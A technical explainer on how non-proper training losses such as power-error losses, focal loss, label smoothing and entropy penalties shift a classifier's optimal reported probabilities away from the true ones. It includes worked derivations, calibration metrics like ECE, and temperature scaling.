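# How non-proper training losses distort model confidence

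## What makes a loss proper, and how is a distortion worked out?

A training loss is a formula that turns a model's output and the correct answer into a single number, and training adjusts the model to lower the average of that number. Classifiers, which sort inputs into categories, and language models, which predict the next piece of a text, usually output probabilities, which people read as confidence. For example, a hospital might send a scan to a second radiologist because the classifier gave "healthy" a probability of only 0.6. Whether that reading is justified depends partly on the loss. A loss is strictly proper if a model can reach the lowest average only by outputting the true probabilities. Under many other losses, a model reaches the lowest average by outputting different numbers, so even a perfectly trained model gives probabilities that are too high or too low, by an amount that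 can be calculated from the formula.

Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, trace proper losses to meteorology, where Glenn Brier proposed a squared-error score in 1950 that forecasters could not expect to improve by misreporting their beliefs. I. J. Good's logarithmic score followed in 1952, and in 1956 John McCarthy stated the general condition for a score to be proper. Forecasting websites still rank their users with these scores. Good Judgment Open uses Brier's score, and Metaculus uses the logarithmic score.

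### A hundred cases, eighty of them positive

Suppose a model receives 100 scans that agree on every feature it uses, and the disease is present in 80 of them. The model cannot tell the scans apart, so it must give all 100 the same probability of disease. The true probability, η, is how often a label is correct among cases the model cannot tell apart. For the label "disease", η is 0.8. The reported probability, q, is the number the model gives for that label.

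If the loss is ℓ₊(q) on a positive case and ℓ₋(q) on a negative one, then the expected loss is the average of the two, weighted by how often each occurs:

L(η, q) = η ℓ₊(q) + (1 − η) ℓ₋(q)

*Composite Binary Losses* (Reid and Williamson, 2018) bases its theory on this quantity. The q that makes it smallest is called the risk minimiser, and it is what a model would output with unlimited data and perfect optimisation.

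Take log loss first, also known as cross-entropy, the usual choice for training classifiers. It equals −log q on a positive case and −log(1 − q) on a negative one, so for the hundred scans

L = −0.8 log q − 0.2 log(1 − q)

dL/dq = −0.8/q + 0.2/(1 − q) = (q − 0.8) / (q(1 − q))

The denominator is positive for every q strictly between 0 and 1. The slope is therefore negative below 0.8 and positive above it, and the minimum sits at q = 0.8. For the Brier score the loss is (1 − q)² on a positive case and q² on a negative one:

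L = 0.8(1 − q)² + 0.2q²

dL/dq = −1.6(1 − q) + 0.4q = 2(q − 0.8)

The minimum is again at 0.8. If we replace 0.8 with η throughout, both derivatives are zero exactly when q = η.

A loss is proper if its expected value is lowest when q equals η, and strictly proper if it is lowest only there. Log loss and the Brier score are both strictly proper. The error count (0 if q is on the correct side of one half, 1 otherwise) is proper but not strictly proper. When η is 0.8, reporting 0.8 gives the lowest possible expected error, 0.2, but so does reporting 0.51 or 0.99.

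Strictly proper losses share an optimum but can score other reports differently. For the hundred scans, reports of 0.7 and 0.9 tie under the Brier score, at 0.17 each, while log loss is 0.526 for the first and 0.545 for the second. The difference comes from the weight w in Reid and Williamson's general formula, which gives the slope of the expected loss for any differentiable proper loss as (q − η) w(q), where w is never negative. For the Brier score as written above, w is 2 everywhere. For log loss it is 1/(q(1 − q)), which is 4 at q = 0.5 and about 101 at q = 0.99, so log loss penalizes misplaced near-certainty heavily. As Waghmare and Ziegel point out, proper losses can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with infinite data.

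### From the expected loss to a distortion map

None of these steps needed the loss to be proper, so the same procedure works for any loss one can write down. At a fixed η, we set the derivative of the expected loss with respect to q to zero, solve for q, and check that the solution is a minimum. If the derivative is never zero, the minimum lies at one end of q's range. The minimising q, as a function of η, is the loss's distortion map. With more than two labels, η and q become lists of probabilities that each sum to one, and we minimise over only the values of q that satisfy this constraint. Log loss is also proper in this case, since its minimum sets every label's q equal to its η.

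A small family of losses shows what can happen. Raise the size of the error to a power p, so that the loss is (1 − q)^p on a positive case and q^p on a negative one. Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, lists an average of this kind among 82 ways of scoring a classifier and notes that powers other than 1, 2 and infinity are rare in practice. They make a good exercise all the same. For p above 1, setting the derivative to zero gives

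q/(1 − q) = (η/(1 − η))^(1/(p − 1))

The ratio η/(1 − η) is the odds, 4 to 1 for the hundred scans. With cubed error (p = 3), the average loss is lowest when the model's output is the square root of those odds, 2 to 1, or a probability of 0.67. With p = 1.5, it is lowest at the square of those odds, 16 to 1, or a probability of 0.94.

| Power p | Best report at η = 0.6 | at η = 0.8 | at η = 0.95 |
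|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| 2 (Brier score) | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 1.5 | 0.69 | 0.94 | 0.997 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The map from η to q can be the identity, as in the second row. It can be distorted but invertible, as at powers 3 and 1.5, where someone who knows the loss can recover η from q. It can also collapse many values of η into one report, as at power 1, where the expected loss is a straight line in q and is lowest at q = 1 for every η above one half. No correction to the report can then recover η, because η = 0.6 and η = 0.95 both give q = 1. Among widely used losses, the focal loss (a variant of log loss popular in object detection) has an invertible map, and the hinge loss of support vector machines has a collapsing one.

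### The right choice with the wrong number

In every row of the table, the report is above one half whenever η is, which is enough for a model that only has to pick a label. A loss is classification-calibrated if its risk minimiser always ranks the truly most probable label first. Charoenphakdee, Vongkulbhisal and colleagues (2020), in *On Focal Loss for Class-Posterior Probability Estimation*, stress that this condition is weaker than strict properness. Every strictly proper loss meets it, but so do some losses that are not proper, such as the focal loss. The name can mislead, because a classification-calibrated loss does not guarantee accurate probabilities.

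The gap matters when someone acts on a threshold other than one half. Suppose the hospital treats patients whose probability of disease exceeds 0.75. The patients in the hundred scans have a probability of 0.8, so they should be treated. A model that perfectly minimises cubed error reports 0.67 for them, so none of them is treated, even though the model chose the more probable label for every scan. Reid and Williamson extend the definition to an arbitrary threshold c, requiring the report to fall on the same side of c as η does, and prove that a loss satisfies this for every c if and only if it is strictly proper. A user therefore needs a proper loss unless they have a single fixed cut-off that they already know.

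### Calibration, and why ECE has no direction

Outside of textbook examples, η cannot be observed directly. Each scan either shows the disease or does not, and there are seldom 100 identical scans to count. An evaluator can check calibration, the agreement between reported probabilities and observed frequencies over many cases. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss et al., 2017) gives the standard example that, of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, about 80 should be correct.

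Calibration is a weaker requirement than q = η. Suppose η is 0.9 for half the inputs and 0.3 for the other half, and the model outputs 0.6 for all of them. The model is perfectly calibrated because 0.6 is the average η, but its output is wrong for every input. A proper loss such as the Brier score distinguishes this constant output from the true probabilities, with an expected score of 0.24 for the former and 0.15 for the latter.

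The usual picture of calibration is the reliability diagram. The evaluator sorts predictions into bins by confidence, often ten or fifteen of them, and plots the accuracy in each bin against its average confidence. A calibrated model lies on the diagonal, and overconfidence (more probability for the favoured answer than its true probability) shows up as points below it. Expected calibration error, or ECE, condenses the diagram into one number:

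ECE = Σ (share of cases in the bin) × |accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin|

ECE uses the absolute difference between confidence and accuracy, so it doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. Suppose a model answers 500 questions with confidence 0.9 and gets 80% of them right, and answers another 500 with confidence 0.6 and gets 70% right. It is overconfident on the first group and underconfident on the second, and its ECE is 0.10. If its accuracy on the second group fell to 50%, it would be overconfident on both groups, but its ECE would still be 0.10.

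Dropping the absolute value bars gives what Lane lists as the expected signed calibration error, which is negative for overconfidence and positive for underconfidence. It is 0 for the first model and −0.10 for the second, but a reader who saw only the 0 would think the first model was calibrated, when its overconfidence and underconfidence have cancelled out. *V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) avoids this cancellation by splitting the absolute error exactly into an overconfident and an underconfident part, which are 0.05 and 0.05 for the first model and 0.10 and 0 for the second. The split is more useful for studying distortions because a single loss can push confidence up in one range and down in another.

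ECE also tends to overstate calibration error, because chance gaps between accuracy and confidence count as error in either direction and so never cancel out. In a bin of 25 cases from a perfectly calibrated model with confidence 0.8, the average gap is about six percentage points. Berta and colleagues tested estimators on data whose true calibration error they knew, and found that most of those fitted on the evaluation data itself were too high in 69 to 98% of trials. According to Lane's review, even the better binned estimators need at least 500 cases to reliably detect a calibration error of 10%, and about 10,000 to detect an error of 2%.

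### Log-odds, links and temperature

Many distortions look irregular as probabilities and simple on another scale. The log-odds of a probability p is log(p/(1 − p)). It is 0 at one half, about 1.39 at 0.8 and −1.39 at 0.2, and it runs to infinity in both directions as p approaches 1 or 0. On this scale the power-error losses do nothing more than stretch or shrink:

log-odds of q = (log-odds of η) / (p − 1), where p is the power

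Cubed error halves the log-odds and a power of 1.5 doubles them.

Log-odds are also close to what a neural network computes internally. Its last layer produces raw scores, or logits, that can be any real number. A link function maps probabilities to scores, and its inverse turns a score back into a probability. For a two-label model with log loss, the usual link is the log-odds, and its inverse is the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−v)) for a score v. Reid and Williamson show that, for a differentiable loss defined on scores, at most one link gives a proper loss. The exponential loss, used in the boosting method of combining weak classifiers, has the inverse link 1/(1 + e^(−2v)). For the hundred scans, the score that minimizes the exponential loss is 0.69, which this formula converts to 0.8. Someone who applied the ordinary sigmoid would get 0.67 and wrongly conclude that the model was underconfident,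 when the error came from the conversion.

Temperature scaling works on the same scale. It divides all of a model's logits by one constant T before converting them to probabilities. For two labels, this divides the log-odds by T. With more labels, it divides the log of the ratio between any two labels' probabilities by T. A T above 1 pulls probabilities towards an even spread, and a T below 1 pushes them towards certainty. The order of the labels stays the same, so the top choice and the accuracy do too. Guo and colleagues chose T by minimising log loss on held-out data, which reduced the ECE of a 110-layer image classifier from 16.5% to 1.3% on a benchmark of small pictures in 100 categories. Temperature scaling with T = 0.5 would also undo the cubed-error distortion exactly. It cannot undo a tilt towards one label, because a log-odds of 0 stays at 0 whatever T is.

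Medical statisticians use the log-odds scale to measure stretch and tilt separately. They fit a line through the outcomes, which *Interpretable and Calibrated Classification of Clinical Data Using Supervised Feature Binarization*, a 2026 paper on clinical prediction, writes in this form:

log-odds of the observed event = a + b × (log-odds of the reported probability)

A calibrated model has intercept a = 0 and slope b = 1. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019) explain in *Calibration* that a slope below 1 means the predicted probabilities are too extreme, a slope above 1 means they are too moderate, and a negative intercept means the model generally overestimates the probability of the event. They give the example of a coronary artery disease model developed on 5,677 patients at 18 European and American centres and tested on 4,888 patients in Innsbruck. The intercept was −1.04 and the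 slope 0.63, so the predicted risks were both too high and too extreme.

A model can overestimate an event's probability and still be underconfident. If it reports a 30% risk where the truth is 10%, its favoured answer is "no event", and it gives that answer 70% where 90% would be right. For the power-error losses, the theory predicts a calibration line with an intercept of 0 and a slope of p − 1, which is 2 for cubed error.

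### Errors that do not come from the loss

Distortion maps and the guarantee behind a proper loss both assume unlimited data and perfect optimisation, which no real model has. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) point out in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* that training searches a restricted family of models, which is unlikely to include one that gives the true probabilities. They prove that a form of calibration still follows under the milder condition that no sufficiently smooth adjustment of the model's final predictions would lower the loss by much. They think well-trained deep networks plausibly meet this condition. The 110-layer classifier evidently did not, at least on new images, since adjusting its predictions with a single constant removed most of its calibration error.

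Log loss is strictly proper and its distortion map is the identity, so that classifier's 16.5% must have another source. Guo and colleagues point to overfitting. Van Calster and colleagues add a cause that no loss could prevent, which is that a model developed where a disease is common will tend to overestimate risk where it is rare.

The word "overconfident" hides this difference. Charoenphakdee and colleagues define it for a risk minimiser, by comparing the best report under a loss with η. This is a property of the formula, and one can establish it without training anything. In most of the calibration literature the word describes a particular trained network whose average confidence exceeds its average accuracy on some set of test cases. If q* is the risk minimiser and q̂ is what the trained network actually reports, the two are parts of one sum:

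q̂ − η = (q* − η) + (q̂ − q*)

The first bracket is the bias built into the loss. The second holds everything else, including limited data, overfitting and a model too simple for the task. The brackets can have opposite signs and cancel. For the hundred scans, cubed error contributes −0.13, so a network whose overfitting adds 0.13 would output 0.8 and look perfectly calibrated. A good reliability diagram is therefore weak evidence that the loss was proper. Charoenphakdee and colleagues offer this kind of cancellation as the reason networks trained with the focal loss, which is not proper, can still have reliable confidence.

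## Why does focal loss make a model report too little confidence?

The focal loss is log loss multiplied by a factor that shrinks as the model becomes more confident in the right answer. If q is the probability the model gives to the true class, the loss is

−(1 − q)^γ log q

The developer sets the exponent γ to zero or more. When γ = 0, the factor is 1 and focal loss is the same as ordinary log loss. Charoenphakdee and colleagues prove that the loss is not strictly proper for any γ above 0.

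*Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection* (Lin, Goyal and colleagues, 2017) introduced the factor to help train detectors that find objects in a single pass, a purpose unrelated to confidence. Such a detector scores up to 100,000 candidate regions per image, of which perhaps one in a thousand contains an object. Suppose it gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 on 100,000 background regions and only 0.1 on 100 regions that contain an object. Under log loss, the background adds about 10,500 to the total and the objects add 230, so training responds mostly to regions the model already gets right. With γ = 2, the setting that worked best in the paper, the loss is a hundred times smaller at 0.9 but only a fifth smaller at 0.1, so the background adds 105 and the objects add 187.

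With this change, Lin and colleagues' detector, RetinaNet, was more accurate than the slower two-stage systems of its day. But they measured accuracy by how well the detector ranked its candidates, and a score can rank candidates well without being a correct probability.

### Why the model stops short of 0.8

Take the hundred scans again, 80 of them with the disease, and suppose that a model reports 0.63 for all of them. Moving up to the true value of 0.8 lowers the loss on the 80 positive scans and raises it on the 20 negative ones:

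| Loss | Total saved on the 80 positive scans | Total added on the 20 negative scans |
|---|---|---|
| Log loss | 19.1 | 12.3 |
| Focal loss, γ = 2 | 4.3 | 12.7 |

Under log loss, when the model raises its confidence above 0.63, the decrease in loss on positive scans makes up for the increase on negative scans. Under focal loss, the increase is almost the same, but the decrease is less than a quarter as large. At 0.63, the focal factor has already cut the loss on each positive scan to 14% of its log-loss value, so becoming more confident can reduce it only a little further. On a negative scan, the true class is "healthy", to which the model gives a low probability, so the factor stays much closer to 1.

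Focal loss was meant to direct training towards hard examples. The model has no way of telling the 20 negative scans apart from the other 80, so extra training on them can't teach it to do so. But the formula depends only on q, so it gives extra weight to an unpredictable outcome just as it does to a mistake that the model could learn to avoid. With two labels, this extra weight always falls on the less likely outcome and pulls the reported probability towards one half.

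### The best report for two labels

The expected loss at a given η is

L(η, q) = −η(1 − q)^γ log q − (1 − η)q^γ log(1 − q)

The derivative is easier to read with a helper function from Charoenphakdee and colleagues:

φ(v) = (1 − v)^γ − γ(1 − v)^(γ−1) v log v

The slope of −(1 − q)^γ log q is then −φ(q)/q, compared with −1/q for log loss, so φ measures how much steeper or flatter the focal loss is. This gives

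dL/dq = −η φ(q)/q + (1 − η) φ(1 − q)/(1 − q)

Setting the slope to zero and rearranging,

η/(1 − η) = [q/φ(q)] / [(1 − q)/φ(1 − q)]

Shah, Cardone and Dytso (2026) prove in *Functional Properties of the Focal-Entropy* that the focal loss is strictly convex in q, so this point is the only minimum. At γ = 0, φ is 1 everywhere and the equation reduces to q = η. For other values of γ, there is generally no simple formula for q in terms of η, so one has to solve for q numerically. At η = 0.8 and γ = 2, q is 0.627.

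The true probabilities are easy to recover from the model's optimal reports. Charoenphakdee and colleagues prove that, for any number of labels, each label's true probability is proportional to v/φ(v), where v is the model's optimal report for that label. For the hundred scans, φ(0.627) is 0.3575 and φ(0.373) is 0.8544, so the ratios are 0.627/0.3575 = 1.754 for "disease" and 0.373/0.8544 = 0.437 for "healthy". Dividing the "disease" ratio by the sum of the two gives 1.754/2.191 = 0.80, the η we started from.

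The gap widens with γ:

| γ | Best report at η = 0.6 | at η = 0.8 | at η = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (log loss) | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.63 |

Charoenphakdee and colleagues prove that, with two labels, the model that minimises expected focal loss is underconfident for every γ above 0, except when the true probabilities are an even split or a certainty. If a hospital treated patients above a reported risk of 0.75, and its model perfectly minimised the focal loss with γ = 2, it would treat only patients whose true risk exceeded 0.95.

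Shah and colleagues checked the prediction on a trained network, using inputs simple enough to estimate η by counting. They reduced 60,000 pictures of handwritten digits to two brightness ratios, top half to bottom half and left half to right half, and sorted each ratio into four ranges. They then trained a small network with γ = 1 to decide from these ranges alone whether the digit was a 1. There were only 16 possible inputs, and the share of 1s among the pictures behind each input served as the estimate of η for that input. The trained network's outputs were all within 0.017 of the predicted minimiser. These conditions suit the formula, because an average of 3,750 pictures per input gave the network plenty of data and little room to overfit.

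### With many labels the error can reverse

Charoenphakdee and colleagues prove that v/φ(v) always increases with v, so even with more than two labels, the reported probabilities rank the labels in the same order as the true probabilities. The label with the highest reported probability is therefore also the most probable one, which makes the focal loss classification-calibrated at every γ.

The size of the top probability is less predictable. φ equals 1 at v = 0, rises to a peak, and then falls to 0 at v = 1. Since the inverse divides each report by its φ, the top label's true probability is higher than its report if φ is smaller there than at the other labels, and lower if φ is larger there. From this Charoenphakdee and colleagues derive conditions on the top reported probability:

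- If it is at or beyond the point where φ has fallen back to 1, the minimiser is underconfident. That point is always below 0.5, so every top report between 0.5 and 1 is too low, whatever γ is and however many labels there are.
- If it is at or below the peak of φ, the minimiser is overconfident.
- Between the two points, the answer depends on the other labels, and one has to apply the inverse to find out.

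The conditions leave out reports that divide the probability equally among some of the labels and give the rest zero, because those match the true probabilities exactly. For γ = 2, φ peaks at about 0.104 and returns to 1 at about 0.298. Suppose a model with 1,000 labels gives its top label 0.10 and divides the remaining 0.90 equally among the other 999. The inverse gives the top label a true probability of 0.084, so the model is overconfident.

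The reversal happens because raising q lowers both −log q, as in ordinary log loss, and the factor (1 − q)^γ. When q is small, the factor is still close to 1, so it barely weakens the effect of lowering −log q, and the drop in the factor itself makes focal loss steeper than log loss. As a result, when the most likely label has only a modest probability and there are many unlikely alternatives, its q gets an extra push upwards.

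Shah and colleagues prove that with two or three labels the loss never raises the top probability. With four it can. For example, if γ is 0.5 and the model reports 0.33 for each of three labels and 0.01 for the fourth, the inverse gives true probabilities of 0.3299 and 0.0102, so the three largest reports are very slightly too high. Overconfidence is guaranteed when the top report is at or below the peak of φ, which requires at least five labels. With K labels the top report is at least 1/K, and Shah and colleagues show that the peak is never above about 0.203, just over the minimum of 0.2 for five labels. In a numerical search, Charoenphakdee and colleagues found overconfidence with as few as five labels, with γ no larger than 0.03 and the report close to an even split. Solving for the γ that puts the peak at exactly 0.2 gives 0.029, which agrees with their search. Charoenphakdee and colleagues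 expect underconfidence to be more common in practice, and a classifier has to be very unsure before its best guess gets only 10%.

Shah and colleagues also find that focal loss generally lowers large probabilities and raises middling ones, but can lower very small ones even further, which they call over-suppression. This is a drawback for a loss that people choose to help with rare classes. They prove that over-suppression cannot happen with two labels, conjecture the same for three, and give an example with four. For any fixed number of labels, it disappears once γ is large enough, and they expect it to be weak in practice.

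### A proper loss with the wrong conversion

Like the exponential loss, the focal loss gives correct probabilities once the user converts the model's output with the right formula. Komisarenko and Kull (2024), in *Improving Calibration by Relating Focal Loss, Temperature Scaling, and Properness*, prove that it is a proper loss applied to a transformed version of the model's output:

focal loss at q = proper loss at p̂(q)

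The transformation p̂, which they call the focal calibration map, is the inverse that Charoenphakdee and colleagues found. For two labels it is

p̂(q) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − q)/q)^γ × [(1 − q) − γq log q] / [q − γ(1 − q) log(1 − q)])

One can treat p̂ as an extra layer at the end of the network, with no adjustable parameters. Training with the focal loss is then the same as training the extended network with the proper loss, and the gradients are identical. At the optimum, the extended network outputs η. For the hundred scans, the extra layer turns 0.627 into 0.8, so the original network must output 0.627. A user who reads that output without applying the extra layer therefore sees a confidence of 0.627 instead of 0.8.

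The proper loss in this decomposition has no closed form because writing it down would require inverting p̂, so its values can only be tabulated. The map has an explicit formula, and a user who knows γ can apply it to a trained model without retraining or extra data.

### How close this comes to a temperature change

For two labels, p̂ is almost the same as temperature scaling with T below 1. Komisarenko and Kull searched for the temperature closest to p̂ at each γ and found a largest difference below 0.001 in probability. The best temperatures lie near a straight line:

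1/T ≈ 0.95γ + 0.85

At γ = 2 this gives 1/T = 2.75, so the true log-odds should be about 2.75 times the reported log-odds. For a true probability of 0.8, dividing the log-odds by 2.75 gives a reported probability of 0.62, close to the exact 0.627. Someone who sees only the outputs could easily confuse focal training with a change of temperature, because the two have similar effects.

Komisarenko and Kull also prove limits on the stretch. Write s for the reported log-odds of the favoured label, so that s is positive. Then

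(γ + 1 − ½ log(γ + 1)) × s < true log-odds < (γ + 1) × s

For the other label, where the log-odds are negative, both inequalities reverse. The upper limit is easy to confirm by rewriting the formula for p̂ on the log-odds scale:

true log-odds = (γ + 1)s − log f

f = [1 + γ(q/(1 − q)) log(1/q)] / [1 + γ((1 − q)/q) log(1/(1 − q))]

f is 1 at an even split. As q increases, the numerator grows and the denominator shrinks, so f is above 1 for any favoured label and the true log-odds must be below (γ + 1)s. The lower limit is equivalent to log f being less than ½ log(γ + 1) × s. At γ = 2 the limits are 2.45 and 3, and the stretch for the hundred scans is 2.68. Shah and colleagues derive the same upper limit differently. They also derive a lower limit of γ, which is tighter than the one here when γ exceeds about 6.4.

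The match with temperature scaling gets worse with more labels. Komisarenko and Kull find 1/T ≈ 0.64γ + 0.91 for three labels and 0.47γ + 0.85 for four, and at large γ the closest temperature can still be off by up to eight percentage points. They also state that the map never lowers the top probability, for any number of labels. This conflicts with the overconfidence result of Charoenphakdee and colleagues. The example with 1,000 labels is a counterexample, since the map lowers the top probability from 0.10 to 0.084. Komisarenko and Kull's proof requires v/φ(v) to be convex everywhere, but it is not convex near zero, where φ is still rising. Their claim holds whenever the top reported probability is above one half.

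### Why one temperature cannot repair three labels

Suppose a model that perfectly minimises the focal loss with γ = 2 reports 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10 for three labels. The true probabilities are then 0.920, 0.055 and 0.026. The focal loss has reduced the ratio between the first and second labels from about 17 to 3.5, but has barely changed the ratio between the second and third, from 2.1 to 2.0. Temperature scaling cannot fully correct this because it raises every ratio to the same power, so correcting the first ratio would distort the second.

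Temperature scaling multiplies the logarithms of all these ratios by the same number. A temperature of 0.44 would restore the ratio between the first two labels, but it would also raise the ratio between the second and third to 4.8. The third label would then have a probability of 0.012, less than half its true value.

Charoenphakdee and colleagues demonstrated the same failure with trained networks. They drew data with one input variable and three classes from distributions they had chosen, so they knew the true class probabilities at every point. They then trained small three-layer networks with log loss and with focal loss at γ = 1 and γ = 5. All the networks picked the most probable class across the whole range and had about the same error rate. The log-loss network also reproduced the true probabilities, but the focal-loss networks gave the top class too low a probability, especially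 at γ = 5.

Temperature scaling, with T chosen to minimise log loss on validation data, moved the focal-loss networks' probabilities closer to the truth but left a large gap. The inverse map needed no fitting and brought both the ECE and the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of the difference between two probability distributions) almost to zero. The setting favoured the inverse map, which is exact only at the risk minimiser, because a network that learns a smooth function of one variable from ample data can get very close to that minimiser. Networks trained on real photographs often stop well short of it, and for some of them the same map makes calibration worse.

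## What does label smoothing do to predicted probabilities?

Label smoothing keeps log loss but changes the training targets. The usual target is one-hot, meaning 1 for the correct label and 0 for the others. Smoothing takes a share α from the correct label and spreads it evenly over all K labels, including the correct one. The target is then 1 − α + α/K for the correct label and α/K for each of the others. With ten labels and α = 0.1, these are 0.91 and 0.01.

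Szegedy and colleagues introduced label smoothing to make image classifiers more accurate. *When Does Label Smoothing Help?* (Müller, Kornblith and Hinton, 2019) reports that it cut one such classifier's error rate from 23.1% to 22.8%. Many training recipes have included it since, and the benchmark in *probly* (2026), a paper on uncertainty-aware machine learning, sets α to 0.1.

### The best report, its ceiling and its floor

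With two labels and α = 0.1, the target for "disease" is 0.95 on each of the 80 positive scans and 0.05 on each of the 20 negative ones. Log loss is linear in the target, so the expected loss depends only on the average target:

0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.77

Log loss is lowest when the report equals this average, so the model should report 0.77. For any η and K, the same steps give

q = (1 − α)η + α/K

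The loss is therefore still strictly proper for the smoothed labels. But users want to predict the real labels, and the loss is not proper for those at any α above 0.

With K labels and smoothing weight α, the reported probability q differs from the true probability η by q − η = −α(η − 1/K). The most probable label always has an η of at least 1/K, so an exact minimiser of the smoothed loss is never overconfident, however many labels there are. An exact minimiser of focal loss sometimes is. Smoothing causes its largest error when one label is certain, a case in which focal loss causes none.

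The range of possible reports depends on K. For α = 0.1 it is:

| Number of labels K | Floor (η = 0) | Best report at η = 0.8 | Ceiling (η = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.73 | 0.91 |
| 1,000 | 0.0001 | 0.7201 | 0.9001 |
| 256,000 | 0.0000004 | 0.72 | 0.90 |

A user who knows α can recover the true probability:

η = (q − α/K) / (1 − α)

For the hundred scans, the inverse gives (0.77 − 0.05)/0.9 = 0.8. A report of 0.97 would give 1.02, which is not a probability, so a model that reports 0.97 cannot be an exact minimiser. A hospital that used an exact minimiser and skipped the second radiologist only when "healthy" got more than 0.96 would never skip one. Near the ceiling of 0.95, a training error of less than one percentage point can hide a tenfold difference in disease risk, because reports of 0.941 and 0.949 correspond to risks of about 1 in 100 and 1 in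 1,000.

### The same map from random labels

Ordinary log loss gives the same result if someone corrupts the data first. Suppose that, with probability α, they replace each label with one drawn at random from all K labels, possibly the original. With two labels and α = 0.1, 5% of the labels end up wrong on average. Of the 80 positive scans, 4 become negative, and of the 20 negative scans, 1 becomes positive. That leaves 77 positives, so log loss is lowest at a predicted probability of 0.77. Smoothing computes the average loss over these random replacements without drawing them.

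At the optimum, smoothing cannot undo noise that is already in the labels. If a fifth of the labels in a two-label dataset are random replacements, log loss is minimised by predicting 0.90 for a case whose true label is certain, and smoothing with α = 0.1 lowers this to 0.86. *A Gift from Label Smoothing* (2022) cites one study in which smoothing helped with noisy labels and another in which it made the probabilities too close to uniform when the noise was heavy. The formula predicts the second result, while the first presumably comes from networks that would otherwise have memorised the wrong labels.

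Smoothing also appears in direct preference optimisation (DPO), which fine-tunes a language model on pairs of answers that people have compared. The loss contains a probability p that people prefer the first answer. *Inducing Robustness in a 2 Dimensional Direct Preference Optimization Paradigm* (2025) assumes that a share ε of the recorded preferences are reversed. The chance of the recorded preference is then (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p), and minimising the negative log of this would recover the true preference rate. The paper then replaces the log of the average with the average of the logs, which gives an upper bound known as the conservative DPO loss. This is two-label smoothing with α = 2ε, and it no longer corrects for the noise. If people truly prefer an answer 80% of the time and ε is 0.05, the recorded rate is 77%, and the conservative loss is lowest at a prediction of 74%.

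### Rewarding spread-out predictions

Entropy measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability. It is zero when one label has everything and highest when all labels have equal shares. Pereyra, Tucker and colleagues (2017), in *Regularizing Neural Networks by Penalizing Confident Output Distributions*, tested a penalty on low entropy as an alternative to smoothing. The loss is log loss minus λ times the entropy of the model's output, where λ is the penalty weight. For two labels the expected loss is

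L = −η log q − (1 − η) log(1 − q) + λ[q log q + (1 − q) log(1 − q)]

Setting its slope to zero gives

η = q + λq(1 − q) log(q/(1 − q))

L is strictly convex, so this point is its only minimum. At η = 0.8 and λ = 0.1, q is 0.778. The equation gives η directly from q, but finding q from η requires a numerical search. With more than two labels, the condition becomes η = q[1 + λ(log q + H)] for each label, where H is the entropy of the whole report. H is at least −log q for the top label, so this penalty never causes overconfidence at the optimum either.

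| True probability η | Smoothing, α = 0.1 | Entropy penalty, λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.590 | 0.591 |
| 0.8 | 0.770 | 0.778 |
| 0.95 | 0.905 | 0.934 |
| 0.99 | 0.941 | 0.983 |
| 1 | 0.950 | 0.99995 |

Label smoothing and the confidence penalty give nearly the same probabilities for doubtful cases but differ more as η approaches 1. *Generalized Entropy Regularization* (2020) writes each method as log loss plus a Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's output and the uniform distribution, with the two distributions in opposite orders. For label smoothing, the divergence grows without limit as any label's probability approaches zero. For the confidence penalty, it can never exceed log K, so strong enough evidence for one label outweighs it.

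### Better calibration than the formula predicts

An exact minimiser of the smoothed loss is underconfident, but Müller and colleagues found that smoothing improved the calibration of trained networks. They compared it with hard (one-hot) labels and with temperature scaling:

| Network and task | α | ECE, hard labels | ECE, smoothing | ECE, hard labels with temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
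| ResNet-56, small pictures in 100 classes | 0.05 | 0.150 | 0.024 | 0.021 |
| Inception-v4, photographs in 1,000 classes | 0.1 | 0.071 | 0.035 | 0.022 |
| Transformer, English-to-German translation | 0.1 | 0.056 | 0.019 | 0.018 |

The two image networks were overconfident when trained on hard labels, so smoothing moved their confidence in the right direction by lowering it. According to the formula, an exact minimiser's average confidence is below its accuracy by α × (accuracy − 1/K). Inception-v4 was right 80.9% of the time, so the expected reduction is 0.081, close to its original overconfidence of 0.071. ResNet-56 was right about 72% of the time, so the expected reduction is only 0.036, yet its ECE fell by 0.126. Most of that improvement must have another cause, probably that smoothing also reduces overfitting.

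In translation, smoothing made the log loss on new text worse even though it lowered the ECE. Müller and colleagues found that the network trained on hard labels had the better log loss at every temperature they tried. In an earlier experiment that they cite, smoothing increased perplexity (e raised to the average log loss) from 4.67 to 4.92, while translation quality improved slightly. If both networks had exactly minimised their training losses, smoothing with α = 0.1 and a large vocabulary would have increased perplexity by a factor of up to 1/0.9, to about 5.19.

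### Smoothing in language-model fine-tuning

Instruction tuning teaches a language model to follow requests by training it on example answers, usually with log loss on each token (a word or piece of a word). Smoothing can be added to this loss by treating the whole vocabulary as the set of labels. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (Huang, Lu and Zeng, 2025) compares three models of 2 to 8 billion parameters, tuned on each of three datasets with and without smoothing at α = 0.1. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, smoothing lowered the ECE in all nine combinations and changed accuracy by at most about one percentage point. For models tuned on Tulu3, ECE fell from 0.050 to 0.012 for Llama3-8B and from 0.341 to 0.020 for Gemma2-2B.

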